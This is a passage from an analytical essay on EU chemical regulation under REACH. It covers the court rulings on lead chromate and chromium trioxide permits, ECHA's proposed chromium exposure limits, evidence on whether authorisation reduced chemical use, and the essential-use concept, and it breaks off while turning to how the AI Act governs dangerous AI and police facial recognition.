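ClientEarth also challenged the finding that no suitable alternative existed. The General Court reviewed this finding only for manifest error, so ClientEarth had to produce enough evidence to make the Commission's factual assessment implausible. The judges would not replace a plausible assessment with their own.

ClientEarth had not named a substitute that the Commission should have considered. It had also criticised SEAC for relying on the recyclers' own price data, some of which was not public, and argued that this encouraged applicants to hide unfavourable information. The General Court acknowledged that applicants might be tempted to do this, but noted that SEAC had looked for public data to check the prices, that ECHA's committees cannot search offices or seize documents, and that ClientEarth had not proposed a better method.

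The judges said that requiring such evidence from ClientEarth did not reverse the burden of proof. This is formally correct, because the recyclers still had to prove their case to the Commission. In practice, the review standard can weaken that burden. If the evidence suggests a 40% chance that a substitute would work, the Commission should refuse the permit, because that doubt is significant. But if the Commission finds that no substitute exists and grants the permit, a challenger has to show that the finding is implausible, which is difficult when the finding is more likely right than wrong.

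Sweden avoided this difficulty because the Commission had recorded its own doubts in the lead chromate permit. The General Court could therefore find that the Commission had made an error of law by granting the permit without completing the required examination, and it did not have to decide whether bismuth vanadate worked. Judges do not defer to the Commission on questions of law, so a challenger has a stronger case if it can show that the Commission skipped a step than if it disputes a technical conclusion.

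This could encourage the Commission to leave its doubts out of its decisions. The duty to investigate and give reasons limits this, since judges can compare a confident decision with the consultation responses and SEAC's opinion. That comparison is only useful if outsiders have submitted specific evidence, as AkzoNobel and BASF did for lead chromates.

ClientEarth and three other groups requested an internal review of the lead chromate permit on 26 October 2016, a month before Sweden sued. The Commission refused, and the groups' case against that refusal was still pending when the Court of Justice ruled for Sweden in February 2021, according to ClientEarth's *EU court closes door to unjustified use of dangerous chemicals* (2021). A win for the groups would have annulled only the refusal to review the permit, whereas Sweden's lawsuit forced the Commission to decide on DCC's application again.

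## Permits that cover hundreds of workplaces: the chromium trioxide case

The European Parliament has the same right to sue as Sweden, and used it against a much larger permit. In December 2020 the Commission authorised several uses of the plating chemical chromium trioxide. A company called Chemservice had applied for the permit, but hundreds of plating shops and factories across Europe relied on it.

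### One application for a whole supply chain

In an upstream application, a supplier or a consortium applies once for everyone further down the supply chain. DCC's application for lead chromates was one, and Boeing Distribution's application to keep preparing metal surfaces with chromium compounds is another. Boeing Distribution's application covers the "aerospace and defence industry and its supply chains", according to ECHA's *Draft Opinion on a Review Report for Chromium trioxide; Sodium dichromate*.

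The arrangement suits small firms. An application costs about €200,000 per use, so 1,000 plating shops applying separately for the same use would spend €200 million, and most of them would be paying consultants to write nearly the same document. About two-thirds of the chromium users that answered a recent ECHA survey were small or medium-sized, and a fifth were micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees.

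ECHA's *Annex XV Restriction Report* (2025) shows how many workplaces can depend on a few permits. In December 2024, authorisations covered 59 uses of chromium trioxide, and customers relying on them had sent ECHA 1,782 notifications, counting each use at each site separately. The Chemservice permit was meant to cover most of these. Companies had registered between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes of the substance a year.

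This convenience leaves the regulator with poorer information. An applicant acting for hundreds of customers has to describe their work in terms that fit all of them, such as "surface treatment", and it often doesn't know how much chromium their workers breathe. Even after years of permits, only a quarter of the 1,578 sites that ECHA mapped from customers' notifications had reported measured emissions to air and water.

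Suppose an upstream permit covers 1,000 workshops, each with 10 exposed workers, for 12 years. Fifty of the workshops supply measurements, which average 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre. If the other 950 have the same average, RAC's curve predicts 6 deaths from lung cancer. If their average is 2 micrograms, it predicts about 23. Workshops that measure exposure carefully may also control it more carefully than the others, so the sample could easily understate exposure.

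### What the Court of Justice found missing

In February 2021, two days before the Court of Justice ruled on lead chromates, a committee of the European Parliament pledged to challenge the permit, Decision C(2020) 8797 (Hunter, 2021, *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, EEB). Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella recommended annulment in October 2022 (Agence Europe, *Advocate General of EU Court of Justice proposes annulling partial authorisation*). On 20 April 2023, the Court annulled most of the permit in case C-144/21.

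The judgment removed the authorisation for three uses, along with the mixing of chromium trioxide for them:

- functional chrome plating, which gives parts properties such as hardness
- surface treatment for aircraft and spacecraft
- surface treatment in other industries, including construction, cars, metal finishing and general engineering

The Parliament had not challenged a further use, the treatment of tinplate. That part of the permit stayed valid until it expired in September 2024, and by then individual tinplate makers had obtained their own authorisations.

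University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) gives two reasons for the annulment. The Commission had weighed the benefits against an inadequate risk assessment, and it had relied on deficient information about alternatives. The lead chromates permit had failed only because of the information about alternatives, so the new judgment extended the courts' scrutiny to the evidence of harm.

According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025), applicants must now provide exposure data that represent every site in the application. For sites without measurements, the applicant must show that working conditions and protective measures are sufficiently similar to those at the measured sites. In the example above, the applicant could still rely on measurements from 50 workshops but would have to explain why the other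 950 resemble them.

On alternatives, the chromium judgment requires the applicant to justify each function it needs and the level of performance the product needs for that function. A plater that says hydraulic rods need a hard coating, for example, must also show how hard it has to be, because a substitute might be softer than chromium and still hard enough. The lead chromates judgment had already rejected a general rule against any loss of performance.

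The description of the use must also be detailed enough for a meaningful analysis of alternatives. The Commission allows applicants to group products that need the same functions and performance instead of assessing every product, but an inspector must be able to tell which group a product belongs to. Phrases such as "various items" and "for demanding sectors" are too broad.

The Commission has also become stricter about claims that customers would reject a substitute, for which SEAC had sometimes accepted weak evidence. The applicant must now provide robust evidence for such a claim. It must also show that it tried to explain to customers why the chemical needs replacing, and that it still cannot accommodate the loss of performance.

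Each of these requirements is reasonable, but together they remove much of the advantage of applying upstream. The applicant has to document conditions at every site and justify the performance of every group of products, which is much of the work its customers had hoped to avoid. As a compromise, the Commission suggests that companies apply jointly if they have the same use and similar protective measures, exposure and emissions.

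### How the users kept working without a permit

The Court kept the permit's effects in place for up to a year, until 20 April 2024, because the use of chromium trioxide would otherwise have gone unregulated. Many companies expected to have to stop after that. The consultancy Compliance & Risks warned that firms reapplying for their own permits would have to stop manufacturing while they waited. It said the wait could last years because the Commission might receive about 1,500 replacement applications. Guidance for the European space sector, reported by Chemycal, also gave 20 April 2024 as the last possible date for continued use.

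The parties had made the same mistake over lead chromates. When the year ran out, the European Commission had not made a new decision, so Chemservice's original application was pending again and its customers could keep using chromium trioxide. They no longer had to meet the permit's conditions and monitoring requirements or notify ECHA. The Commission noted that the permit holder in an earlier case had voluntarily kept to at least some of its permit's conditions. In May 2025, more than a year after the deadline, the Commission still had not decided.

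The right to continue comes only from that original application. Two consortia representing most of the permit's users, CTACSub2 and the aerospace group ADCR, had already filed review reports to extend the permit. Once the permit lapsed, there was nothing to extend, and the Commission began treating the reports as new applications that had missed the latest application date. If the Commission refused the original application first, the platers would have to stop until it decided on the new applications.

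Thousands of jobs therefore depended on the fact that the Commission had not yet decided on an application that the Court had found inadequate. Whatever it thought of the original application, the Commission had a strong practical reason to decide on the replacements first.

In response to the judgment, the Commission checked all its pending applications and found that 12 did not meet the new standard, mostly because the applicants had not properly justified the functions and performance they needed. It asked them for more information, which SEAC then had to assess. The Commission chose not to reopen permits it had already granted under the old approach, since nobody had challenged them within the two-month limit and they were expiring or due for review anyway.

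### From hundreds of applications to one rule

The system was already overloaded. Since 2015, ECHA had received several hundred applications to use hexavalent chromium compounds, far more than expected when the Commission put them on Annex XIV. The annulment risked adding many more, because plating shops that could no longer rely on their suppliers' permits had good reason to apply for their own.

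On 27 September 2023, five months after the judgment, the European Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium trioxide and the acids made from it. The Commission wrote that authorisation was "no longer appropriate to control the risk" from these substances, and also cited unfairness to applicants waiting for decisions. The restriction would start on the day the substances left Annex XIV.

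ECHA then found that companies could avoid a narrow restriction by switching to related chromium compounds. The European Commission's *Amendment complementing the request of 27 September 2023* (2024) therefore added nine more entries from Annex XIV, as well as barium chromate, which had never needed a permit. It left out lead chromates because they serve a different function and ECHA had received no new applications for them. Authorisation had ended the legal use of those pigments in the EU, but had created a queue of applications for chromium plating.

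ECHA published its proposal in April 2025. It would ban every use of the listed compounds outside six broad categories. Within those categories, any company could continue without a permit if it kept its workers' exposure and its emissions below fixed limits. ECHA compared three sets of limits:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker limit for mixing and for plating metal (micrograms per cubic metre) | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
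| Worker limit for primers and other surface treatments | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Worker limit for plating plastic and for additives and process aids | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Yearly emissions to air, per site | 2.5 kg | 0.25 kg | 0.025 kg |
| Yearly emissions to water, per site | 15 kg | 1.5 kg | 0.15 kg |
| Companies already meeting the worker limits | about 90% | about 62% | about 32% |
| Cancers avoided among workers over 20 years | 6 | 120 | 150 |
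| Jobs lost | 230 | 3,500 | 8,400 |
| Health benefits over 20 years | €331 million | €1.07 billion | €1.30 billion |
| Costs over 20 years | €314 million | €3.23 billion | €12.01 billion |

The worker limits are averages over an eight-hour day. ECHA chose them from a range between 5 micrograms, the existing EU workplace limit, and 0.01 micrograms, below which laboratories can't reliably detect the substance. It derived the emission limits from the risk to neighbours. A site that releases 50 grams a year to the air gives people nearby a lifetime lung cancer risk of about one in a million. ECHA halved this to 25 grams for Option 3, because about one in twenty of the areas it mapped contained more than one site. It multiplied the 25 grams by 10 for Option 2 and by 100 for Option 1.

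ECHA considered prescribing equipment, such as particular kinds of ventilation, instead of a numerical limit, but found it couldn't predict exposure from the equipment a site used. Plating shops differ too much, and the ones with the most dangerous processes have often bought the best controls. A numerical limit also lets each company find the cheapest way to comply.

One widely repeated figure for the restriction's benefits is wrong. Textination's *ECHA proposes restrictions on chromium(VI) substances to protect health* reports that the restriction could avoid up to 195 cancer cases each year. ECHA values each avoided case at roughly €6 million, so 195 a year would be worth more than €20 billion over 20 years, about twenty times the benefits ECHA calculated for Option 2. The figure makes sense as a 20-year total that covers both workers and people living nearby.

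### Choosing the limits

ECHA judged Option 1 proportionate and Option 3 disproportionate. It said Option 2 might be proportionate if decision-makers gave more weight to workers' health than to business losses. It left that choice to them and drafted legal text for both milder options.

Most of the cost of Option 2 comes from companies that say they would close, relocate or try to switch to a substitute. For workers whose companies stay open, the health benefits are worth €532 million and the protective equipment costs €171 million. The losses and unemployment from companies giving up chromium cost about €2.55 billion.

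That figure rests on what companies told ECHA they would do, and they had an interest in making strict limits look ruinous. ECHA suspects they exaggerated, because controlling exposure would cost them far less than closing. Companies that feared closure may also have been more likely to respond to the survey, which covered 675 of about 2,000 users. If every company that would give up chromium had responded, closures and switching would cost a third as much, or about €850 million. But total costs would still be at least €1.5 billion, so Option 2 would still fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits.

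The emission limits in Option 2 also cost more than they save (€520 million against €360 million), whereas those in Option 1 save more than twice what they cost. This suggests combining a stricter worker limit with Option 1's looser emission limits. ECHA considered such a combination, with a limit of 1 microgram for all workers, and concluded that it too might be proportionate.

Option 1 is weaker than it appears. For metal platers, its worker limit is the one workplace law already sets, and nearly 90% of its benefits come from reducing emissions. ECHA's calculations also use a baseline in which the substances have already left Annex XIV, so they do not measure what would be lost by ending the permits. The Commission has to consider that loss separately, because it wants to be sure that removing the substances from Annex XIV would not weaken protection.

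### What a general rule gains and gives up

The restriction would bind all 2,000 or so users on the same date, including those now working without permit conditions. An inspector could measure the air in a workshop and compare it with a numerical limit, without interpreting an application written by a supplier in another country. Nobody would wait years for a decision, and a mistake in one application could not threaten a whole industry.

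However, no company would have to show that it lacked an alternative. A plater that met the limits could go on using chromium trioxide after all its competitors had switched, and would never face a review. The Court of Justice had demanded more detailed descriptions of uses so that the Commission could look for substitutes, but ECHA deliberately made its six categories broad. ECHA also did not consider whether society should accept a carcinogen for a decorative finish.

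The Commission had asked for options that would encourage substitution, but ECHA acknowledges that all three of its options would reduce the incentive to look for substitutes, at least in the short and medium term. A company that has spent money on containment has less reason to replace the chemical, whether under a restriction or a permit, and a company about to replace the chemical has no reason to buy better ventilation. ECHA proposes giving companies 18 months to meet the limits, and says it would have needed to allow more than five years if substitution had been the main aim.

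In its defence, ECHA argues that none of the six categories has a simple replacement. The known alternatives generally perform less well, and adopting them would probably raise production costs by 10% to 20%. A European firm that switches may also lose customers to foreign platers that still use chromium. ECHA also argues that once exposure is low enough, the money might do more good elsewhere. This argument is serious for aircraft parts that have no substitute, but much less convincing for products that competitors already make without chromium. The permit system was designed to let regulators distinguish between these cases, which they cannot do with an exposure limit.

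Firms that have already switched would find it hardest to recover their investment under Option 1, because their rivals could carry on almost unchanged. Option 3 would protect them best from European competitors, though not from imports.

For platers, the main attraction is certainty. After the judgment, the industry association ERA complained in *News on the authorization for chromium trioxide in Europe* that the supply chain had no authorisation. Only about 6% of the platers in ECHA's survey said the worker limits in Option 2 would make them give up chromium. But FGK, which represents companies that plate plastics, told ECHA that many of them already face fierce price competition, so even affordable equipment could hurt their business.

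Aerospace firms have more to lose from strict limits. About 41% of companies that spray or brush on primers, mostly for aircraft and defence, said they would give up chromium under Option 2. Most of these companies already comply if inspectors take account of the respirators that sprayers wear, rather than measuring only the air in the room. In other surface treatments, which include some aircraft maintenance and repair, 22% of companies said they would give up chromium. ECHA warned that losing this work to other countries could harm the resilience of Europe's aerospace industry.

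Trade unions, employers and governments all sit on the EU's Advisory Committee on Safety and Health at Work. The highest risk the committee recommends accepting from such carcinogens corresponds to 1 microgram of hexavalent chromium, a fifth of the present legal limit. Only Options 2 and 3 would bring every worker's exposure to that level or below. ECHA estimates that under Option 2 the health benefits to workers, at €711 million, would exceed the €433 million cost of unemployment from closures. However, the workers who lost their jobs would not be the ones who gained cleaner air.

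After the annulment, the campaign groups ClientEarth and ChemSec told the industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, that the unlawful permit was "the tip of the iceberg" of a lenient policy. Their open letter, *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, called on the Commission to change how it grants permits. For chromium, the Commission instead proposed a system without permits, which would remove the test it had twice failed to apply properly.

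### The position in late 2026

ECHA's committees postponed the adoption of RAC's opinion on the proposal from March to June 2026 because of the volume and complexity of outside comments, according to Eurofins' *Chemicals* (2026). SEAC agreed a draft opinion and opened it for comment from 17 June to 17 August, with a final opinion to follow at a later meeting, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). Companies could use this consultation to submit evidence on alternatives, costs and how long they would need to adapt, according to a notice from the Irish business group Ibec, *European Chemical Agency Consultation* (2026).

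After the final opinions, the Commission still has to choose the limits and get the restriction adopted. ECHA assumes in its report that the restriction will take effect in 2028. The authorisation requirement applies until the substances are removed from Annex XIV.

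## What the permits have achieved and what they have cost

By June 2025, companies had applied for 585 uses of Annex XIV substances, counting requests to extend existing permits. Doyle (2025) reported for ECHA in *Authorisation and Restrictions* that hexavalent chromium accounted for 55% of these uses, and the octylphenol and nonylphenol ethoxylates in laboratory kits for another 25%. Nobody had applied to use 27 of the 59 listed substances.

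Applications come in waves because each substance has its own deadline. ECHA received 77 in 2016 but only six in 2018, and a total of 217 by December 2020. It received about 230 more from 2021 to 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium, according to *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a summary of ECHA's figures by the consultancy CIRS Group. Many came from companies that applied individually after the Court of Justice annulled most of the Chemservice permit.

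### How often the Commission refuses

Refusals are rare. In its 2021 review, ECHA wrote that its committees, RAC and SEAC, had recommended authorising every application by then. This slightly overstates their approval, because SEAC declined to recommend a review period for coal tar pitch in clay targets and found that two applicants had not ruled out alternatives to DEHP. More often, the committees responded to weak evidence by recommending a shorter permit. Applicants asked for 11.5 years on average, and for as long as 27 years, while the committees recommended an average of 8.8 and shortened the period for 42% of uses.

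By the end of 2018, the Commission had made 182 decisions, counting each applicant and use separately. Most of the refusals it cites as proof of its strictness came later. In a January 2025 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, it listed seven recent proposals to refuse a permit. At least five came after the General Court's lead chromates judgment of March 2019: one for DCC's pigments, two for coal tar pitch, one for MOCA and one for DEHP. The other two were for sodium dichromate, a chromium compound. The MOCA and DEHP applicants withdrew before the Commission could adopt its decisions, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*.

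The DEHP case illustrates the change. In 2019 the Commission drafted permits for some uses by Deza and Grupa Azoty despite SEAC's doubts about alternatives. Grupa Azoty withdrew in April 2020. The Commission later proposed to refuse Deza, which withdrew in March 2023. Similarly, DCC received a permit in 2016 and a refusal in 2022.

The number of formal refusals understates how strict the Commission has been. It leaves out withdrawn applications. For DEHP alone, the European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) lists five of these, along with three permits and no refusals. It also leaves out partial permits, such as one that the European Commission (2026) gave a Romanian company in February for etching plastic parts of coffee machines and bathroom fittings with chromium trioxide. Even so, seven proposed refusals are very few for a system that has handled hundreds of uses.

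### Delay and expense

ECHA's committees, RAC and SEAC, deliver their opinions within the legal time limits, according to Doyle. The long delays begin at the Commission, which has three months to draft a decision after receiving the opinions. The European Ombudsman found that it took 14.5 months on average and several years in some cases. The committees may already have spent ten months on their draft opinions, so an applicant can easily wait more than two years for a draft decision. Discussions in the REACH Committee can then add months or years.

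In June 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, confirmed an earlier finding that these delays amounted to maladministration. Her office had inspected the files on 12 applications. The Commission blamed an unexpected number of applications, the need to recheck pending cases after the court judgments, and disagreements among member states. Anjinho accepted that these factors may have contributed, but said they did not excuse missing a legal deadline. She also criticised the Commission for consulting member states before it finished its drafts, which may lengthen the process and makes it harder for the public to see who is responsible.

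The Ombudsman's office wanted the Commission to reject applications promptly if they lacked the necessary information. It said the committees first check only whether an applicant has filled in every part of the application, so serious gaps can remain unresolved for years. The Commission replied that almost all of the committees' opinions were positive and that companies would sue if it refused applications despite those opinions.

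Prompt rejection would work best for applications with obvious gaps, such as missing exposure data. It would do less to speed up disputed cases like DCC's, because the General Court requires the Commission to investigate when outsiders contradict an applicant. Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to keep an inadequate application pending, because the Commission lost both the lead chromates case and the chromium trioxide case after following the committees' opinions.

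The direct cost to companies is modest, averaging €200,000 per use. About a quarter of that goes on ECHA's fees, a third on the applicant's own staff and the rest on consultants and other services. The fees range from about €1,000 per use for a micro-enterprise to €54,000 for a large company. ECHA estimates, from a survey that only 40% of applicants answered, that all applicants together spent €7 million to €9 million a year from 2013 to 2019. That is about a thousandth of the yearly benefits that SEAC attributed to the authorised uses of carcinogens. Chromium users who received a recommendation for 12 years had spent about twice as much as those who received one for up to seven years.

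These figures leave out the authorities' costs and the effects of uncertainty. One company used less than 10 kilograms a year of the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane to develop a cancer treatment, in hygienic conditions with little exposure. Its foreign owner moved production outside the EU because it did not want to apply for a permit when the outcome was uncertain. ECHA cautions that it is hard to know why any company relocates, but the €200,000 cost of applying was probably not the main obstacle for this one.

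### How far use has fallen

ECHA's *Changes in market volumes of chemicals subject to authorisation in 2010-21* (2022) estimates that the volume of these substances on the EU market fell by about 600,000 tonnes, or 45%, between 2010 and 2021. It estimates that volumes fell by about 170,000 tonnes, or 20%, after the substances' sunset dates. The changes vary widely between substances, and most have more than one possible explanation.

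| Substance | Change in volume, 2010–21 | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Five phthalates, mainly DEHP | −90% | The EU also restricted four phthalates in articles from July 2020 |
| Trichloroethylene | −95% | Many companies switched to a similar solvent |
| Chromium trioxide | −40% | The economic downturn after 2009 may explain part of the fall |
| Coal tar pitch and anthracene oil | −25% | Finished imports, such as clay targets, are not included |
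| Diglyme, a solvent | +10% | Applicants showed that exposure stayed below a safe level |

Coal tar products and DEHP made up about nine-tenths of the tonnage in applications up to 2020, so the overall percentage mostly reflects a few bulk chemicals. A tonne of DEHP and a tonne of chromium trioxide also pose very different risks. The data are incomplete because companies state a volume when they register a substance but do not have to report it every year afterwards, so ECHA filled many gaps with estimates.

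The larger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without authorisation. The European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation in 2010-2021* reports that volumes fell by 14% per year after the sunset dates, compared with 4% per year from 2010, and concludes that authorisation drove reductions in many cases. ECHA looked at the same numbers but wrote that it could not demonstrate a causal effect, because it had no data on similar substances outside Annex XIV.

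### Comparing listed substances with others

Sweden has better data because companies there report yearly volumes of hazardous chemicals to a national register. Denmark's environmental protection agency (Danish EPA, 2019) turned to the Nordic registers because earlier studies had relied largely on interviews. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021) then used the Swedish register to estimate the effect of listing.

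The study covered 97 substances from 1992 to 2016. By the end of that period, all were on the Candidate List and 36 had moved on to Annex XIV. To estimate what the volumes of those 36 would have been without the Annex XIV listing, the study used a weighted average of the other substances' volumes that had closely followed those of the 36 before the listing. It then measured how far the 36 fell below that average afterwards.

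They used logarithms because the volumes range from kilograms for some substances to millions of tonnes for others. The average difference was −0.528, which converts to a percentage as follows:

1 − e^(−0.528) ≈ 0.41, or a 41% reduction.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 3% to 64%, so the true effect could be very small or larger than the headline figure. The analysts also reran the calculation as if each listing had happened three years earlier and found no effect. This makes it less likely that companies were already abandoning these chemicals for some other reason.

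This is the best evidence that Annex XIV reduces use, but its comparison group was also under regulatory pressure. If companies expected the other Candidate List substances to reach Annex XIV and began replacing them early, the study understates the effect of the whole process. If they replaced an Annex XIV substance with one that was only on the Candidate List, the comparison group's volume rose and the study overstates the effect. The study also can't detect whether Swedes began importing goods made abroad with the same chemicals. ECHA acknowledges the import problem and says the result may not hold for the rest of the EU.

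The same report examines whether the Candidate List alone reduces pollution. After ECHA listed 1,2-dichloroethane, industrial releases of it to water fell by about 66% compared with a weighted average of five other pollutants. ECHA considers it plausible that companies cut their use because of the listing. But over 99% of the substance's use is exempt from authorisation, according to ECHA's 2022 report, because manufacturers mainly turn it into PVC. The listing could explain the fall if the small remainder caused most of the releases, but the study did not test this. For two other groups of pollutants, the results were too unreliable for ECHA to claim any effect.

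### Whether listing or the permit decision causes substitution

The Swedish study estimates the effect of putting a substance on Annex XIV, but not the separate effect of granting or refusing a permit. To isolate that, researchers would have to compare companies that narrowly obtained a permit with similar companies that narrowly missed one, and the Commission has refused too few permits for a convincing comparison.

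A small survey gives some idea of when companies decide to replace a substance because of authorisation. Of the 48 that said they had done so, 10% decided when authorities first screened the substance, 25% when it joined the Candidate List, 21% when ECHA recommended it for Annex XIV, 27% when the Commission listed it, and 17% at the application stage. ECHA writes that about 65% acted after the Annex XIV listing, but its percentages for that period add up to 44%. The higher figure includes the 21% that acted on the recommendation.

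On this evidence, companies make most substitution decisions before anyone applies for a permit. The glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, for example, had long used arsenic trioxide, which had a sunset date of May 2015. Instead of applying, they looked for substitutes with help from an Italian government research programme, and some stopped making the kind of glass that needed arsenic. The average concentration of arsenic in the island's air fell from 200 to 4 nanograms per cubic metre.

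The permit decision still matters to such companies. Listing puts pressure on them because they expect permits to be expensive, temporary or hard to obtain. If the Commission had given every applicant a cheap 27-year permit, the Murano glassmakers would have had much less reason to change their recipes.

ECHA also credits the review of existing permits with reducing use. By December 2020, 24 authorised uses had expired or were about to, and ECHA had received review reports for only eight. The companies had originally applied for 19,168 tonnes a year but asked to continue with 587, a reduction of 97%. This comparison probably overstates the effect of reviews, because companies may have used less than they originally applied for. In addition, about a quarter of the uses that the committees had assessed by then were bridging applications, in which the company had already identified a substitute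 and planned to switch, so the permit may have delayed the switch rather than caused it.

### Replacements and imports

Using less of a listed substance improves health only if its replacement is safer. Slunge, Andersson and Sterner (2022), in *REACH authorisation and the substitution of hazardous chemicals*, surveyed companies that had used trichloroethylene to clean metal parts. Most had switched to perchloroethylene, a similar solvent that let them keep the same machines and routines at low cost. The EU classifies trichloroethylene as a proven carcinogen and perchloroethylene as a suspected one. The switch may have reduced the risk somewhat, but by much less than the 95% fall in trichloroethylene volumes.

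Authorisation also does not cover most imported goods. Applicants reported emitting 1.9 tonnes of nonylphenol ethoxylates a year, while the EU's pollution register recorded the equivalent of about 42 tonnes in 2017. ECHA thinks much of the difference probably came from imported clothes and other textiles, which release the chemicals when washed. If so, ending every authorised use would have removed less than 5% of the recorded emissions. A restriction on these chemicals in textiles took effect in 2021. Shooters released about 145 tonnes of coal tar pitch a year from imported clay targets and 157 tonnes from European ones, according to their international federation.

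### Which chemicals reach the lists

The results also depend on which substances the authorities choose to list. *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2022) compared how toxicity, economic interests and the available scientific knowledge affect a substance's chance of joining the Candidate List. Regulators were less likely to list a substance if companies made it in the European Economic Area or imported it, and this was the most important factor. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Economic interests cloud hazardous chemicals reductions*, the researchers conclude that regulators focus on less important chemicals and so reduce hazards less than expected.

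According to the University of Gothenburg, an earlier study by Coria suggests that governments mainly propose listing substances for which they expect little opposition from other countries or from companies at home.

Part of this pattern has more innocent explanations. Companies may abandon a chemical as soon as they expect authorities to list it, so nobody is making it by the time it is listed. Listing an unused chemical can also stop companies from adopting it as a substitute. But if regulators avoid commercially important substances, even a large effect per listing will do little for public health.

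The findings also weaken a common argument for authorisation. ECHA's 2021 review treats a lack of applications for a substance as a clear sign that companies have replaced it. By August 2022, nobody had applied for 25 of the 59 substances, but only five of those 25 had been registered in 2010, according to ECHA's study of market volumes. The other 20 may already have had little or no European market.

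### Two explanations for a high approval rate

If the Commission approves nearly every application, it may be too lenient, or companies with weak cases may not be applying. Suppose companies use a newly listed substance in 100 ways, and 60 of these have a good alternative. With a strict regulator, companies might switch in all 60 cases and apply only for the other 40, and every application would succeed. With a lenient regulator, they might also apply for 30 of the 60, and the approval rate would still be 100%, even though 30 of the 70 applications should have failed.

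Telling these situations apart would require knowing how many permits cover products that competitors already make without the substance. An independent panel could ask suppliers of alternatives and companies that had switched to examine a random sample of granted permits. Researchers could also track companies that used a substance before it was listed and find out whether those that never applied for a permit had better alternatives than those that did.

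Changes in the legal standard provide another test. If weak cases had never been filed, stricter rules would lead to few new refusals. The Commission's reversals on Deza and DCC suggest that it had been too lenient in at least some cases before 2019. After the chromium trioxide judgment, it also found that 12 pending applications fell short of the new standard. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because a company that has not properly documented the performance it needs may still have no alternative.

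There is also good evidence that the system deters weak cases, since most companies in ECHA's survey decided to switch before applying. Both explanations, deterrence and leniency, are therefore probably true to some extent. Leniency is most likely where the committees had the least information, as in broad applications from suppliers such as DCC and Chemservice.

### The essential-use concept

REACH's conditions for a permit do not directly address whether society needs the product. The Commission can authorise chrome plating for bathroom taps if no suitable alternative can produce the finish and the benefits outweigh the risk, even though people could use a different kind of tap.

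The essential-use concept would change this. It comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Commission promised to introduce it more widely in its chemicals strategy of October 2020. In April 2024 the Commission published criteria for applying it to the most harmful substances. A use is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

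- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
- There are no acceptable alternatives.

A chrome finish on a tap would normally fail the necessity condition, so there would be no need to decide whether a substitute was shiny enough. A corrosion-resistant coating on landing gear would probably pass, and the decision would then depend on the alternatives. The criteria also require only that an alternative perform well enough for society, so an applicant could no longer rule out a slightly duller finish just by reporting that its customers disliked it.

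The concept could make some decisions faster, but it would shift the argument to what society needs, and officials would have to decide, for example, whether a coating for a historic building or a sports car counts as critical. Many cases would be harder to decide than the tap, because the same plating line may coat parts for both ambulances and luxury cars. A strict rule could also force a factory to close even if its use of a chemical exposes almost nobody.

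The 2024 criteria for essential use are guidance and do not change the conditions in Article 60. Legislators would have to write the concept into REACH before the Commission could refuse a permit just because a use was not essential.

### The abandoned revision of REACH

The Commission acknowledged in its 2018 review of REACH that authorisation needed simplifying, and in its 2020 strategy it promised a full revision. When it consulted on the plan in 2021, it described authorisation as a heavy burden on companies and authorities. The EEB (2021) rejected this description in its response. It agreed that authorities needed relief but argued that the companies that profit from hazardous chemicals should carry the burden.

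The Commission preferred to rely less on individual permits. It told the European Ombudsman that restrictions may be less burdensome because companies do not have to apply, and that it had become more cautious about adding substances to Annex XIV. Anjinho objected that administrative convenience was not a good reason to keep substances off the list. The Commission's argument is strongest for chemicals with hundreds of similar users, as with chromium plating, and weaker for those with a handful of specialised users, where a few permits may be easier to manage than a restriction with an exception for each user.

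After several postponements, the Commission produced a draft revision in September 2025. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the draft on 26 September. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. She argued that reopening REACH was wrong when companies needed legal certainty and predictability, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The article also describes growing pressure from member states, notably Germany.

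The European chemical industry association Cefic and its German counterpart VCI had warned about global competitiveness and supported the decision. Civil society groups opposed it and blamed industry lobbying. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026), one of these groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, and 14 with civil society. The count is evidence of unequal access, but not of how much the meetings affected the decision.

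Campaigners lost their best opportunity to put the essential-use concept into REACH. Companies avoided stricter rules but still have the slow permit procedure that many of them dislike. The Commission can still amend the annexes with the member states' approval, without a full legislative procedure. The National Law Review predicts some changes by this method but no reform of the authorisation procedure. The compromise text on ECHA that member states endorsed in July 2026 also leaves the authorisation articles unchanged.

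Even without a revision, the Commission can rely less on permits by listing fewer substances and by moving listed ones from Annex XIV to a restriction, as it plans to do with chromium. It has extended many chromium permits to 1 July 2030, according to the regulatory news service CDX. ECHA assumes that the chromium restriction will take effect in 2028, so these permits should remain valid until it does, unless it is more than two years late.

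## Who has to prove what under today's AI rules and proposals

Lawmakers are considering how to control AI models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks unaided or help someone make a biological weapon. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any US federal law requires a company to justify such a model before building or releasing it. The AI Act's closest equivalent to a REACH permit applies to police forces that want to identify people in public places.

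### Police use of facial recognition

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, prohibits police from using real-time biometric identification in public, for example with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Article 5 allows exceptions only where the use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
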